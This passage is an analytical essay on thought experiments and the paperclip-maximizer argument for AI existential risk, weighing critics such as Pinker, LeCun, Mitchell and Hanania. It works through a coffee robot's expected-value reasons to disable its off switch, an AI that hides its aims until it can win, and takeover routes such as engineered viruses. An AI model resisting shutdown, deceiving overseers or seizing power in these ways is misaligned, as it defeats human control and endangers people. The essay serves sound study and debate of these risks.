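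The philosopher Tamar Gendler used this case to defend the opposite view. In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), she argued that reasoning about particular things in an imaginary scene can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information would not. Galileo's example may be such a case. An Aristotelian could escape the written argument by denying that two balls on a string have any single weight or speed, but that reply is hard to take seriously once one pictures the balls and the string. Norton can respond that picturing them reminds us of what we know from handling things tied together, and that this knowledge is a tacit premise that anybody can write down. He adds that one thought experiment that nobody could rewrite as an argument would defeat his thesis, and that he has little hope of finding one.

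The disagreement between Norton and Gendler matters less than it seems in judging a story about AI. If Norton is right, a story with no argument behind it supports no conclusion. If Gendler is right, a story could sometimes support a conclusion by itself, but anyone who claims that a particular story does so still has to explain what picturing it adds. Galileo's readers had handled balls and string all their lives, but nobody has handled a superintelligent machine, so readers bring much less tacit knowledge to a story about one.

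### Which detail does the work, and for which lesson?

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, called such stories "intuition pumps", a term he coined in 1980 to criticise John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for handling Chinese symbols so well that his replies look like a native speaker's. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program wouldn't either. Dennett liked intuition pumps and thought Plato's cave was one, but he disagreed with Norton about what they are. "They're not arguments, they're stories", he said in John Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996). Such a story gets its audience to say "Aha!" without stating a conclusion.

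Dennett's advice for checking such a story came from Douglas Hofstadter, his co-editor on a book about the mind. Hofstadter treated the story as a machine with many settings and said to turn all the knobs. In *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, Dennett compared this to working out what an unfamiliar gadget does. If the intuition survives changes to details that look irrelevant, it probably doesn't come from them. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on the method, lists five knobs that Dennett and Hofstadter turned on Searle's Chinese room: what the system consists of, how accurate the computation is, how large the system is, what sort of being works inside, and how fast it works. Dennett later changed the level of description by asking readers to consider the whole system and what it would have to compute to hold a conversation. It was then no longer obvious that nothing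 there understood Chinese. He took this to show that Searle had failed to prove machine understanding impossible, but not that any existing machine understood anything.

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright noticed a different problem, which can arise even when a story's details are sound. In *Models* (2010), she distinguished fables, which generally come with their lesson attached, from parables, which need an interpretation from outside. Her notes cite the biblical parable of the labourers in the vineyard, in which an employer pays the men who worked one hour the same penny as those who worked all day. The story seems to be about wages, but Matthew's gospel offers it as a lesson about the kingdom of heaven. Cartwright was writing about models in physics and economics, which often describe an imaginary situation in very little detail. She thinks these models tend to be like parables,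 so somebody has to decide from outside the model how abstract the lesson should be.

Cartwright's sense of "parable" is narrower than the one used here, but the paperclip story as retold fits it. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom first stated the lesson that artificial minds need not have human motives, then gave the paperclips as an example, so the original story was a fable in her sense. People who retold it left out the lesson, and their listeners supplied their own, often that you should be careful what you wish for.

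### Delete, swap, reverse

One can turn these ideas into a test that takes a few minutes on paper. The reader first writes the story's conclusion as one sentence because, as Cartwright points out, a story without a stated moral can seem to support several. The reader then notes whether that sentence is a possibility claim, that something can happen, or a likelihood claim, about how probable it is. The last step is to make three changes to the story and check after each one whether the conclusion is still supported.

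One test, which applies Norton's elimination thesis, is to remove the story and list the premises that remain. If they support the conclusion as well as before, the story was an illustration. If they don't, either the argument depended on the story or its teller left some premises unstated, and trying to write those premises down usually shows which. *The Perils of Parables*, a blog post about the habit of teaching by story on LessWrong, gives a reason to do this deliberately. A reader who meets the story first has to work back from it to the principle, and may be enjoying it too much to object. The remaining premises may still be false, so passing this test doesn't show that the conclusion is true.

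One test is to swap the story for another with different details, which Dennett calls turning the knobs. The swap has to change something that could matter. Cartwright similarly complains that modellers who vary their assumptions to see whether a result is robust usually don't vary them very much. Replacing paperclips with staples changes too little. It would be more informative to give the machine a goal it can finish, rivals of equal ability, or only a year to operate.

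**Reverse its ending.** Keep the set-up and tell the story so that it comes out the other way. Norton collects pairs of thought experiments that do this, and one of them concerns a helicopter. Suppose a rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v*, which gives a lift of *mv*. Double the rotor's radius and it sweeps four times the area. Halve its rate of turning, and (for a suitable blade design) the air moves at *v*/2 and the rotor shifts 2*m* of it each second. The lift is

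$$2m \times \frac{v}{2} = mv,$$

the same as before. Repeat this without end, and an infinitely large rotor that isn't turning at all still lifts the helicopter. Now start again with a small rotor at rest. It produces no lift, and doubling its size doesn't help, however often one does it. So an infinitely large rotor at rest lifts nothing.

Norton holds that at least one thought experiment in such a pair contains a false premise or a bad inference, and that one must be able to find the fault in the thought experiment itself, not just know from elsewhere that its result is wrong. The obvious candidate here is the step to infinity, because every finite rotor in the first story is turning, and it is not clear that we can learn anything from them about one that isn't.

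One way to tell is to give the story the opposite ending. If that ending fits the set-up equally well, the set-up doesn't favour either. If the teller has to change the set-up to make it fit, the change points to a premise. Dennett did this with Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white laboratory and learned every physical fact about colour vision. Jackson argued that she learns something new when she first sees red, so not all facts are physical. Dennett's Mary walks out and remarks that colour is just as she thought it would be. To rule out Dennett's ending, Jackson would need a reason why complete physical knowledge could not have prepared her, and that is the point in dispute.

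A reversed story can undermine the original without being very plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) compares it to a defence lawyer's alternative account of the evidence, which needs only enough plausibility to raise a reasonable doubt. This applies when the original is meant to show that something must be so. If the original is meant to show only that something can happen, an alternative ending doesn't undermine it, because both endings can be possible.

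### Four jobs for a story

How much a result on the test matters therefore depends on the job the story is doing.

| Job | If one deletes the story | If one swaps its details | If one reverses its ending | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | The conclusion keeps its support | The conclusion keeps its support | The conclusion keeps its support | Nothing about the story; a critic has to attack the argument |
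| Counterexample to a general claim | The general claim stands until somebody finds another exception | Any other coherent exception will do | A case that fits the claim doesn't remove the exception | Incoherence, or a case the claim never covered |
| Analogy offered as evidence | The conclusion loses that support | Support rises or falls with the closeness of the comparison | An equally close comparison with the opposite outcome cancels it | A relevant difference, or a closer comparison |
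| Forecast | There is no forecast left to assess | It becomes a different forecast | The forecaster has to show why one ending is likelier | Evidence that a step is improbable, or, eventually, events |

Isaac Newton's cannon is an illustration. He pictured a gun firing a ball further and further, until the ground curves away as fast as the ball falls and the ball circles the Earth, as the Moon does. Newton could reach the same result by calculation, so it doesn't matter that no such gun existed. An illustration can be bad if it misleads people about the argument, but replacing it doesn't weaken the argument.

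A counterexample does more, because a claim about every case fails if it has one exception. The exception doesn't have to be common, or even actual when the claim is about what is possible, but it does have to be coherent. In *Thought Experiments* (2005), the philosopher Rachel Cooper proposes that someone performing a thought experiment adjusts their picture of the world to fit a "what if" question and follows the adjustments through. The scenario is possible if the result is a consistent model, and impossible if no consistent model can exist. In practice people stop before they have followed everything through, so failing to notice a contradiction is weaker evidence that a scenario is possible than having a consistent model.

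An analogy offered as evidence can fail in more ways than an illustration can. The familiar case must really have the feature in question, and AI must resemble it in whatever respect produces that feature. If someone can state that respect exactly, the general principle may apply to AI directly, and the analogy then becomes an illustration because the argument no longer needs the familiar case. If nobody can state it, the analogy may still be some evidence, as a drug trial in rats is before anyone understands how the drug works, but only to the extent that there is independent reason to think the two cases are alike.

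Stories are worst suited to forecasting. Yudkowsky warned about this in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. People who heard that he worked on AI would bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films were observed cases. He pointed out that a storyteller has to choose one definite event after another, whereas an honest forecaster would spread probability over several outcomes. Adding detail makes the problem worse, because it makes a story more convincing but less likely to happen as told. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that they all happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. This doesn't make the general outcome unlikely, since events could reach it by other routes, but the story can't be the evidence for it. The same warning applies to Yudkowsky's paperclip story.

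### Running the test on the paperclips

The paperclip story describes a very intelligent machine that isn't benevolent, and that single case is enough to refute the claim that any very intelligent machine would be benevolent. The story would refute the claim equally well if the machine computed digits of pi instead of making paperclips. Changing the ending so that the machine is kind wouldn't rescue the claim, since a kind machine in one story is compatible with an indifferent machine in another. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes both kinds of machine.

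All this assumes that the story is coherent, and telling it doesn't establish that. Müller and Cannon suspect that a mind of such broad ability would also question its own goal, and anyone who shares that suspicion will answer that the machine is impossible. The formal definition from the LessWrong wiki offers some defence from outside the story, because an agent that always picks the action it expects to yield the most paperclips is easy to specify and hard to find a contradiction in. That is close to what Cooper's account requires. It would justify saying that such a machine is possible in principle, whether or not anybody could build one, and the general claim about benevolence would then be false.

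Keith Henson in effect tried to reverse the ending when he objected that the machine would move on to better ways of keeping papers together. To do so, he had to treat paperclips as a means, so his version shows that the story depends on their being the final goal. Other happy endings require other changes, such as penalizing the machine for using steel or letting it gain more by cooperating with humans than by fighting them. Each change removes something that the structural argument has to assume about a dangerous system, and a reader who tries several of them will have rebuilt much of the argument without the story.

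The lesson about careless instructions depends on the stationery company's order. If one replaces that order with a goal that emerged in training, the machine behaves exactly as before, but nobody has worded anything carelessly.

Finally, the claim that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity has whatever support the five premises and their evidence give it, with or without the paperclip story. If the machine in the story cared only about this week's output, no disaster would follow. Neither version gives any evidence about which of the two machines developers are more likely to build.

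Dennett believed that thought experiments become less useful the further they depart from reality, and he dismissed cases that are only logically possible, such as a cow that gives birth to an atom-for-atom copy of a shark. The paperclip maximizer is less remote, since nothing in the story breaks a law of physics, but its single unlimited goal is a large departure from anything companies are trying to make. That departure doesn't matter when using the story to refute a claim about all possible minds, but it matters a good deal when using it to guide expectations about the minds people will actually build.

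### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, made this distinction in 2024 in a general attack on analogies about AI risk. One of his examples came from AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had told an interviewer that training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming, but it is alien to the person raising it and could tear that person's face off once it grows up. Barnett asked why she had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He allowed that the chimpanzee works well for conveying that misalignment is logically possible, but he saw no reason to prefer it to the dog for conveying that misalignment is plausible.

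Barnett changed one detail, replacing the chimpanzee with a golden retriever, and got the opposite ending, so the analogy fails the test as evidence, though it can still serve as an illustration. His claim that the dog is equally valid also needs support. Golden retrievers are gentle because people bred dogs for it over many generations, so the comparison is apt only if AI training selects for good behaviour about as reliably, including in situations the trainers never see. If it doesn't, the chimpanzee is the apt comparison. Once that condition is stated, the argument needs neither animal, and whether training meets the condition is an empirical question.

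Barnett wanted writers to replace most of their analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself, and he offered a picture of what he expected, in which people shape AI systems to fill roles in human society, the systems learn from human data, and progress is gradual. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. A commenter replied that it wasn't an alternative to analogy. Without an explicit model, the commenter wrote, such an extrapolation rests on informal intuition and readers can't inspect the reasoning, whereas an open analogy at least lets them see what the speaker is assuming. Another commenter thought the picture depended on an unacknowledged analogy, because describing AIs as born into our society invites readers to think of them as children, and so as unlikely to kill everyone. Barnett answered that he had marked the passage as an evocative picture, not an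 argument.

The commenters are right that removing the metaphors from a forecast doesn't make it evidence. But if Barnett's picture rests on intuition, that doesn't make the chimpanzee analogy any better supported. An extrapolation has an advantage over an analogy only when the forecaster says which quantity is rising, how it has behaved so far, and what observation would show that the trend had broken. Barnett did not go that far, and said that he wasn't proposing a detailed model. Readers can test his picture the same way as the paperclip story, by removing the word "straightforward", starting from a different trend, such as how long AI systems can work without supervision, and seeing whether the same future still follows.

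## Do critics who attack the paperclip story miss the argument?

Removing the paperclip story is also a way to test an objection. Critics who have found a weakness in the argument, and not just something silly about paperclips, will still have an objection, which they can restate as a denial of one of the argument's five premises: that people will build very capable systems, that these systems will pursue goals, that the goals may be the wrong ones, that gathering resources and staying switched on help achieve most goals, and that humans couldn't stop such a system.

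### "So brilliant" and "so imbecilic"

The best-known objection comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He describes an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that turns the reachable universe into paper clips. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because the builders would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet "so idiotic" that they gave it control of the universe without testing it. The AI would also have to be "so brilliant" that it could rewire brains, yet "so imbecilic" that it caused havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker argues that engineers can't forget to install the ability to work out what a speaker means, because that ability is part of intelligence.

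This is a strong objection to the story of the careless wish, in which a machine turns people into paperclips because its owner asked for "as many as possible." That machine has misunderstood an ordinary English phrase, and a superintelligence wouldn't. But in the version Yudkowsky defends, the machine could know exactly what its makers meant, and explain it better than they could, and still pursue something else because training left it with a different goal. Understanding the intended goals doesn't make a system adopt them, just as a swindler can understand what his victim wants without wanting it himself.

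Pinker accepts the distinction behind this reply. Earlier in the same essay, where he argues that clever robots would have no reason to enslave anyone, he writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" and that goals are extraneous to intelligence. That is close to the orthogonality thesis. But when he criticizes the paperclip story, he has to assume that a machine able to understand a wish will tend to fulfil it, and he doesn't argue for that. He does say that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, but those are the agent's own goals, and a machine with only one goal has no conflict to settle.

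Pinker's argument about enslavement also leaves out instrumental convergence. He traces the human urge to dominate rivals and amass resources to natural selection, and sees no reason why intelligent machines must share it. Bostrom could agree, since instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such an urge. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) recalls an encounter at which Pinker raised an objection that Häggström had answered minutes earlier by explaining the difference between instrumental and final goals. That is only Häggström's account, but Pinker's 2019 essay also leaves out this distinction.

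Pinker's point about the builders is stronger. He expects engineers to develop AI in small steps, testing and adjusting it as they do other technologies, and he points out that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks. This is an objection to the premise that humans couldn't correct a dangerous system, and it doesn't depend on paperclips. Its weakness is that governments and engineers learned from accident statistics, as Pinker says, and so from accidents that society survived. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply to arguments of this kind that humanity would probably get only one chance with a superintelligence. Pinker's record of success is relevant if smaller failures come first and people learn from them, but much less relevant if humanity can't recover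 from the first serious failure.

Pinker has also dismissed the worry without giving a reason to think any of its premises is false. In *A detailed critique of one section*, Torres, who writes about existential risk, had accused him of misrepresenting ideas and misquoting sources in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker wrote that the threats he worries about are "not AI turning us into paper clips" but climate change, nuclear war, economic stagnation and authoritarian populism.

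The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacks the argument's second premise. In an essay published by his firm, a16z, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code, and that it doesn't have goals because it isn't alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will. If goals required life, the premise would fail, but Pinker's essay explains why they don't. Following Norbert Wiener, Pinker describes purpose as the control of operations to change the world, guided by the difference between its current state and a goal state. A chess program has a purpose in this sense, and MIRI's argument doesn't require any more than that. Andreessen's objection applies to stories in which machines come alive, which the structural argument doesn't mention.

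He also asks what would falsify the claim, which is a better question. Nobody can test a prediction of human extinction before it comes true, but researchers can test some of the premises separately, for example by checking whether trained systems work around obstacles or try to avoid shutdown. Advocates make this harder when they add, as MIRI does, that a dangerous system would behave well until it had a real chance of winning. If good behaviour is such weak evidence of safety, they should tell sceptics what would lower their estimate of the risk. Andreessen then questions the motives of people paid to worry about AI and compares the movement to an apocalypse cult. Bad motives are a reason to check someone's claims carefully, but the premises can still be true.

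### Knowing what people value, and caring about it

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a more careful objection in a paper on fallacies about AI. She wrote that the thought experiments of Bostrom and of the computer scientist Stuart Russell seem to assume that a system could be superintelligent "without any basic humanlike common sense", while keeping the speed and precision of a computer. She argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape our thinking and our objectives. In her view, common sense, desires and a sense of self seem to be closely connected in human intelligence.

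Whether this objection applies to the orthogonality thesis depends on what common sense includes. The machine in the story can know that people need air and don't want a planet covered in paperclips, and it would need a great deal of such knowledge to outwit anyone. It lacks common sense only if the term also covers treating those facts as reasons to stop. Mitchell's evidence is that knowing such facts and caring about them go together in humans. But the thesis is about all possible minds, and evidence about humans doesn't show that a mind with the knowledge but not the concern is impossible.

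Her evidence is more relevant to what is likely. Developers train current systems on an enormous amount of human writing, in which knowledge of what people value and concern for it appear together. A system that learned one might usually learn the other, which could make it very hard to produce a mind that cares only about paperclips. This would weaken the step from "goals may differ" to "goals probably will differ", which is the step the pessimists most need. Mitchell came close to this position in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, saying of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". But she stated this as a belief, and she would need evidence about training to make it an argument.

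Few critics deny the orthogonality thesis outright, but a blogger known as Lumpenspace did so in 2026 in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast about AI doom. "I don't believe in orthogonality," he said. He thinks that as minds become more intelligent, their goals shift towards gaining more intelligence, and that nobody will see a universe of paperclips because making them is boring. This is a real objection to a premise, but it is not reassuring. Lumpenspace rejected Shapira's suggestion that, on this view, intelligence bends towards morality. He put the chance that no biological humans will remain at perhaps 30 per cent, and described this as humanity being superseded, not eliminated. So a critic can reject the thesis and still think the outcome its defenders fear is fairly likely. Anyone who wants to reassure people this way has to show that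 intelligent minds converge on goals that leave room for humans, which interesting goals might not do.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell's best-known example uses a coffee-fetching robot instead of a paperclip factory. Even without a survival instinct, a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the same point with the same line on *Making Sense with Sam Harris*. In 2019 Russell and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in public about whether the example shows anything worrying.

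Russell's side fits into a short calculation. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Somebody will switch it off on the way with probability $p$. Disabling the switch removes that danger but takes time and might go wrong, which lowers the chance of delivery by $c$. The robot expects $1-p$ if it leaves the switch alone and $1-c$ if it disables it, so it disables the switch whenever

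$$p > c.$$

If the robot has a 2 per cent chance of being switched off, and disabling the switch lowers its chance of success by half a percentage point, it disables the switch. If disabling the switch doesn't lower its chance of success, any chance of being switched off is enough reason to disable it.

LeCun's answer, in outline, was that no competent engineer would give a powerful machine such a bare objective. Engineers would include safeguards, and add more when they saw behaviour they hadn't foreseen. In the calculation, that means subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ for interfering with the switch, so that the robot disables it only if

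$$p > c + \lambda.$$

With a penalty of 0.5, the robot leaves the switch alone unless it thinks somebody is more likely than not to use it. Both calculations are correct. Russell's result follows from an objective that contains only coffee, and LeCun's from changing that objective. Neither needed to argue about whether fetching coffee is a sensible goal for a machine. They disagreed about which objectives people will manage to give machines, the subject of the argument's third premise.

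The penalty covers only the interference that its designers thought of. If the robot can get the same result by locking the kitchen door, or by setting off while its owner is asleep, $\lambda$ doesn't apply. LeCun's side can answer that engineers will find these tricks and penalise them too. Russell's side can reply that a more capable robot will find tricks its designers don't know about, and that the designers would have to survive each one to learn from it.

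Russell's own remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want, so that a person reaching for the switch gives it evidence about their wishes. Suppose the robot assigns a 60 per cent chance that its owner would welcome the coffee, worth 1, and a 40 per cent chance that the coffee would do harm, worth −2. If it carries on regardless, its expected payoff is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If it lets an owner who knows the answer decide, it gets 1 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an expected payoff of 0.6, so it does better with a working switch. The advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain that it is right, even if it is wrong. So Russell also thought that a better design could solve the toy problem, and the open question is how hard the real problem would be to solve.

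LeCun's more recent case also consists of premises that can be examined separately. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into chains of premises. LeCun's chain includes the forecast that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them, and that these assistants will work like spam filters. It also includes the claims that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs and that new techniques spread too fast for anybody to gain a lasting advantage. The paper compares this chain with the reasoning of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ on how fast capabilities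 will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the podcast. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers and judged that 82 per cent of the pairs about existential risk were contradictory, against 37 per cent for jobs and 26 per cent for human relationships. The disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes, and less from values. They used language models to do the sorting, although two human coders checked the extracted chains for a sample of thirty speakers. The guests also had hours to explain themselves, unlike newspaper columnists.

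### From a computer to the politburo

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, begins *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (the Chinese Communist Party) by retelling the story with a paperclip company and its "stupid executives". He then separates the story from the point it illustrates, writing that a superintelligence will find it useful to control resources and to prevent humans from turning it off, whatever it wants. He objects to the premise about power, but warns readers that he is a novice on AI and that his confidence is "pretty low".

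Hanania argues that extra intelligence often brings very little. Some problems, such as multiplying 5 by 5, are too easy for it to help. Others are too hard. No amount of intelligence on any scale we know would persuade Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs. Hanania suspects that most problems are of one kind or the other, and that we overlook this because we focus on the few tasks that clever people can do and other people can't. He then imagines the machine trying to rise through California politics to control the federal government and then the rest of the world, and finds the plan absurd.

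*Comments on "Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?"* collects replies from Hanania's readers, who argued that killing is easier than control. One described an engineered virus that infects everybody silently before it turns deadly, which wouldn't require understanding how politburo members deal with one another. Another pointed out that a driver can get from Los Angeles to New York without a model of every other driver, and that a president can kill millions of people with the nuclear codes while knowing nothing about them. Hanania conceded that complexity theory, which he had thought a useful approach to the problem, "seems wrong now". A third reader thought speed mattered more than intelligence, since a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a second as about eleven days.

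The readers conceded something too, perhaps without noticing. A machine that killed everybody would still need electricity, chips and repairs. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a 2023 essay by Blake Richards and others that compares AI's dependence on humans to our dependence on oxygen-producing plants. Pinker likewise says that a superintelligence without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". One of Hanania's readers dealt with this by having the machine develop humanoid robots, sell them at a large profit, and only then release the viruses. That could happen, but the machine would have to design, mass-produce and sell the robots while dealing with competitors, customers and regulators. It would therefore need some of the control over people that the viruses were supposed to make unnecessary.

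Hanania's objection is therefore a reason to think a takeover attempt is less likely to succeed, and the chance of success is one of the two quantities that decide whether an attempt is worthwhile. How much less likely depends on when the attempt happens. In an economy that ran on robots and automated factories, a machine could get rid of humans without losing its supplies, and people might build that economy for ordinary commercial reasons.

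A professor in Sydney made a similar objection in 2026, in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*. The paperclip scenario "confuses intelligence with power", the professor wrote, because turning the planet into factories would require planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers. This objection addresses the premise about stopping the system, but it assumes, as the story does, a machine that makes its plans public. A system that hid its aims, or pursued them through companies that profited, would meet fewer of these obstacles. The professor compares the paperclip factories to today's data centres, which companies are still building despite growing opposition.

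Other critics trust people to avoid the danger. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" is "Don't build one", and in 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument about checkpoints. Before AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get hold of weapons and then fail to shut it down. People could intervene at any of these points.

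Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence is built would offer little protection, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks and copy itself to other machines. They infer these abilities largely from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Hanania's distinction applies here, since a system could be far better than any human at breaking into networks and still fail to break into a particular one. We can't tell from the definition which ones it could enter.

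They have a stronger case about the decision to build. People would have to recognise a dangerous system before it existed and then agree not to make it. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for in 2023. Several executives have since endorsed slowing down for safety reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), so the laboratories' unwillingness may not be permanent.

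### Harms that have already happened

Critics who work on AI ethics usually have a different complaint. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on bias, has described talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two forms of the same hype. All three want regulators to deal with current harms, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and misinformation.

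This criticism is about evidence and priorities. It doesn't depend on paperclips or contradict any of the five premises. Harm to people from biased systems is documented, and there is no comparable record for human extinction. Even if the premises are true, they can be a poor reason for a legislature to postpone a privacy law.

Swoboda and colleagues restate the complaint as a causal argument so that they can test it. On this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet, all of which distracts from present harms. They accept that funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also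 note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Citing work by Erich Grunewald, they report that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while concern about extinction rose.

They conclude that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported, and as a claim about total attention it does look weak. But their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 and can't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. They allow that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and toxicity from training data might be a priority on one view of the risk and ineffective on another. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, so if Gebru's question about interests applies to the companies,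 it applies here too.

Their reconstruction also omits part of the complaint. They say they were aiming for a plausible line of thought, not an exact interpretation of any critic, and they took much of the material from press reports. Someone could accept that attention isn't a fixed quantity and still ask why regulators should give a chain of untested premises as much weight as documented injuries. To answer, a defender would have to estimate how likely the disaster is, and the story gives no basis for an estimate.

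### "Science fiction"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Newspapers explained the warning with the paperclip story and looked for sceptics. The Los Angeles Times quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks. He said of the doomsday arguments, "I think they're sci-fi", and added that they appeal to a childish style of thinking and help AI labs recruit.

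The label "science fiction" is fair if it refers to the details of the story, which nobody claims are true. O'Connell (2026) retells the story with a stationery company in the Irish Times column *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, and calls it "deliberately absurd" and a way to understand the rationalist thinking then gaining ground in Silicon Valley. But an invented story can illustrate a true generalisation. To use the label against the argument, a critic has to identify a premise that holds only in fiction.

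Despite its headline, Il Foglio's *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026) treats Bostrom's worry about intermediate goals as a risk worth understanding. It describes as science fiction a malevolent AI that becomes conscious and rebels, as in *The Terminator*, but puts Bostrom's worry in a separate category, in which people who mean no harm cause serious problems by accident. In the English translation, Bostrom's machine makes staples instead of paperclips, which doesn't affect the point.

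In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Philip Ball describes extinction by AI as a story the industry has imposed, and says the real counter-argument is about framing, not probabilities. He quotes Bender's complaint about how news coverage constructs expertise. He has a point about broadcasters who assume the people building a technology know best where it will lead. His account of the story's origins is less convincing. Ball himself mentions that Bostrom's book gave the warning in 2014, and the paperclip story dates from 2003, long before Anthropic and OpenAI existed. The companies may benefit from the story now, but that doesn't show whether the premises are true.

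People who call the takeover story science fiction often add that the real danger is other people, who might use AI to build weapons or trust it too much. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human weaknesses such as ignorance, carelessness and malice. Society already has good reasons to reduce these, so there is little need to study takeover by a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues accept that careful people would prevent many serious risks from AI, but they reply that separate teams could each behave reasonably and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can count that as frailty too, since somebody should have noticed the danger. But then every technological accident comes from frailty, and the advice to reduce it is empty until somebody specifies which weaknesses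 matter, which may require studying the takeover scenarios after all.

Critics have their strongest case when an advocate presents a story as something that happened. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has repeatedly told audiences that OpenAI's GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a human through Taskrabbit and lied to him about having a vision impairment. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter calls this account "wildly misleading", citing transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment. Harari offered his story as evidence, so correcting the facts weakens it, whereas nobody could refute the paperclip story by showing that no such factory exists.

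News reports also pass on a garbled version of the parable. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* describes an AI that people tell to produce as many paper clips as possible, then explains the example as a goal that humans may find desirable but that turns out to be a "false utopia". Bostrom's 2003 paper treats the paper clip maker and the false utopia as separate failures, and nobody would find a planet of paper clips desirable. The article ends its account with Bostrom's advice to be careful what we wish for, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Even Swoboda and colleagues, who defend the worry, begin their summary of it with the difficulty of specifying what we want and with King Midas, whose wish turned his food to gold. A critic who has read these accounts and replies that a clever machine would understand the wish is responding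 to what advocates wrote.

### The tally

In this table, an attack "lands" if it gives a reason to doubt a premise or a claim that advocates actually make, even if it doesn't refute the claim.

| Attack | What it strikes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker: a clever machine would understand its orders | The story of the careless wish | Lands only on a misreading that advocates helped to spread |
| Pinker: intelligent machines need not crave power | An urge that the argument doesn't assume | Misses |
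| Pinker: engineers test and improve what they build | The premise that humans couldn't correct the system | Lands, if smaller failures come first |
| Andreessen: machines are not alive and so have no goals | The premise about goals, with a requirement it doesn't contain | Misses |
| Andreessen: nobody can falsify the prediction | Forecasts of extinction | Lands where advocates don't say what would change their minds |
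| Mitchell: superintelligence would include common sense | The orthogonality thesis | Misses the thesis, but could land on the claim that goals will probably be wrong |
| Lumpenspace: intelligent minds don't have boring goals | The orthogonality thesis | Reaches it, but with little support and no comfort for humans |
| LeCun: engineers would build in safeguards | The premise about wrong goals | Lands |
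| Hanania and CNA: intelligence is not power | The premise that humans couldn't stop the system | Lands, more heavily on early and sudden takeovers |
| Gebru, Bender and Hanna: present harms should come first | Priorities and standards of evidence | Lands there and leaves the premises alone |
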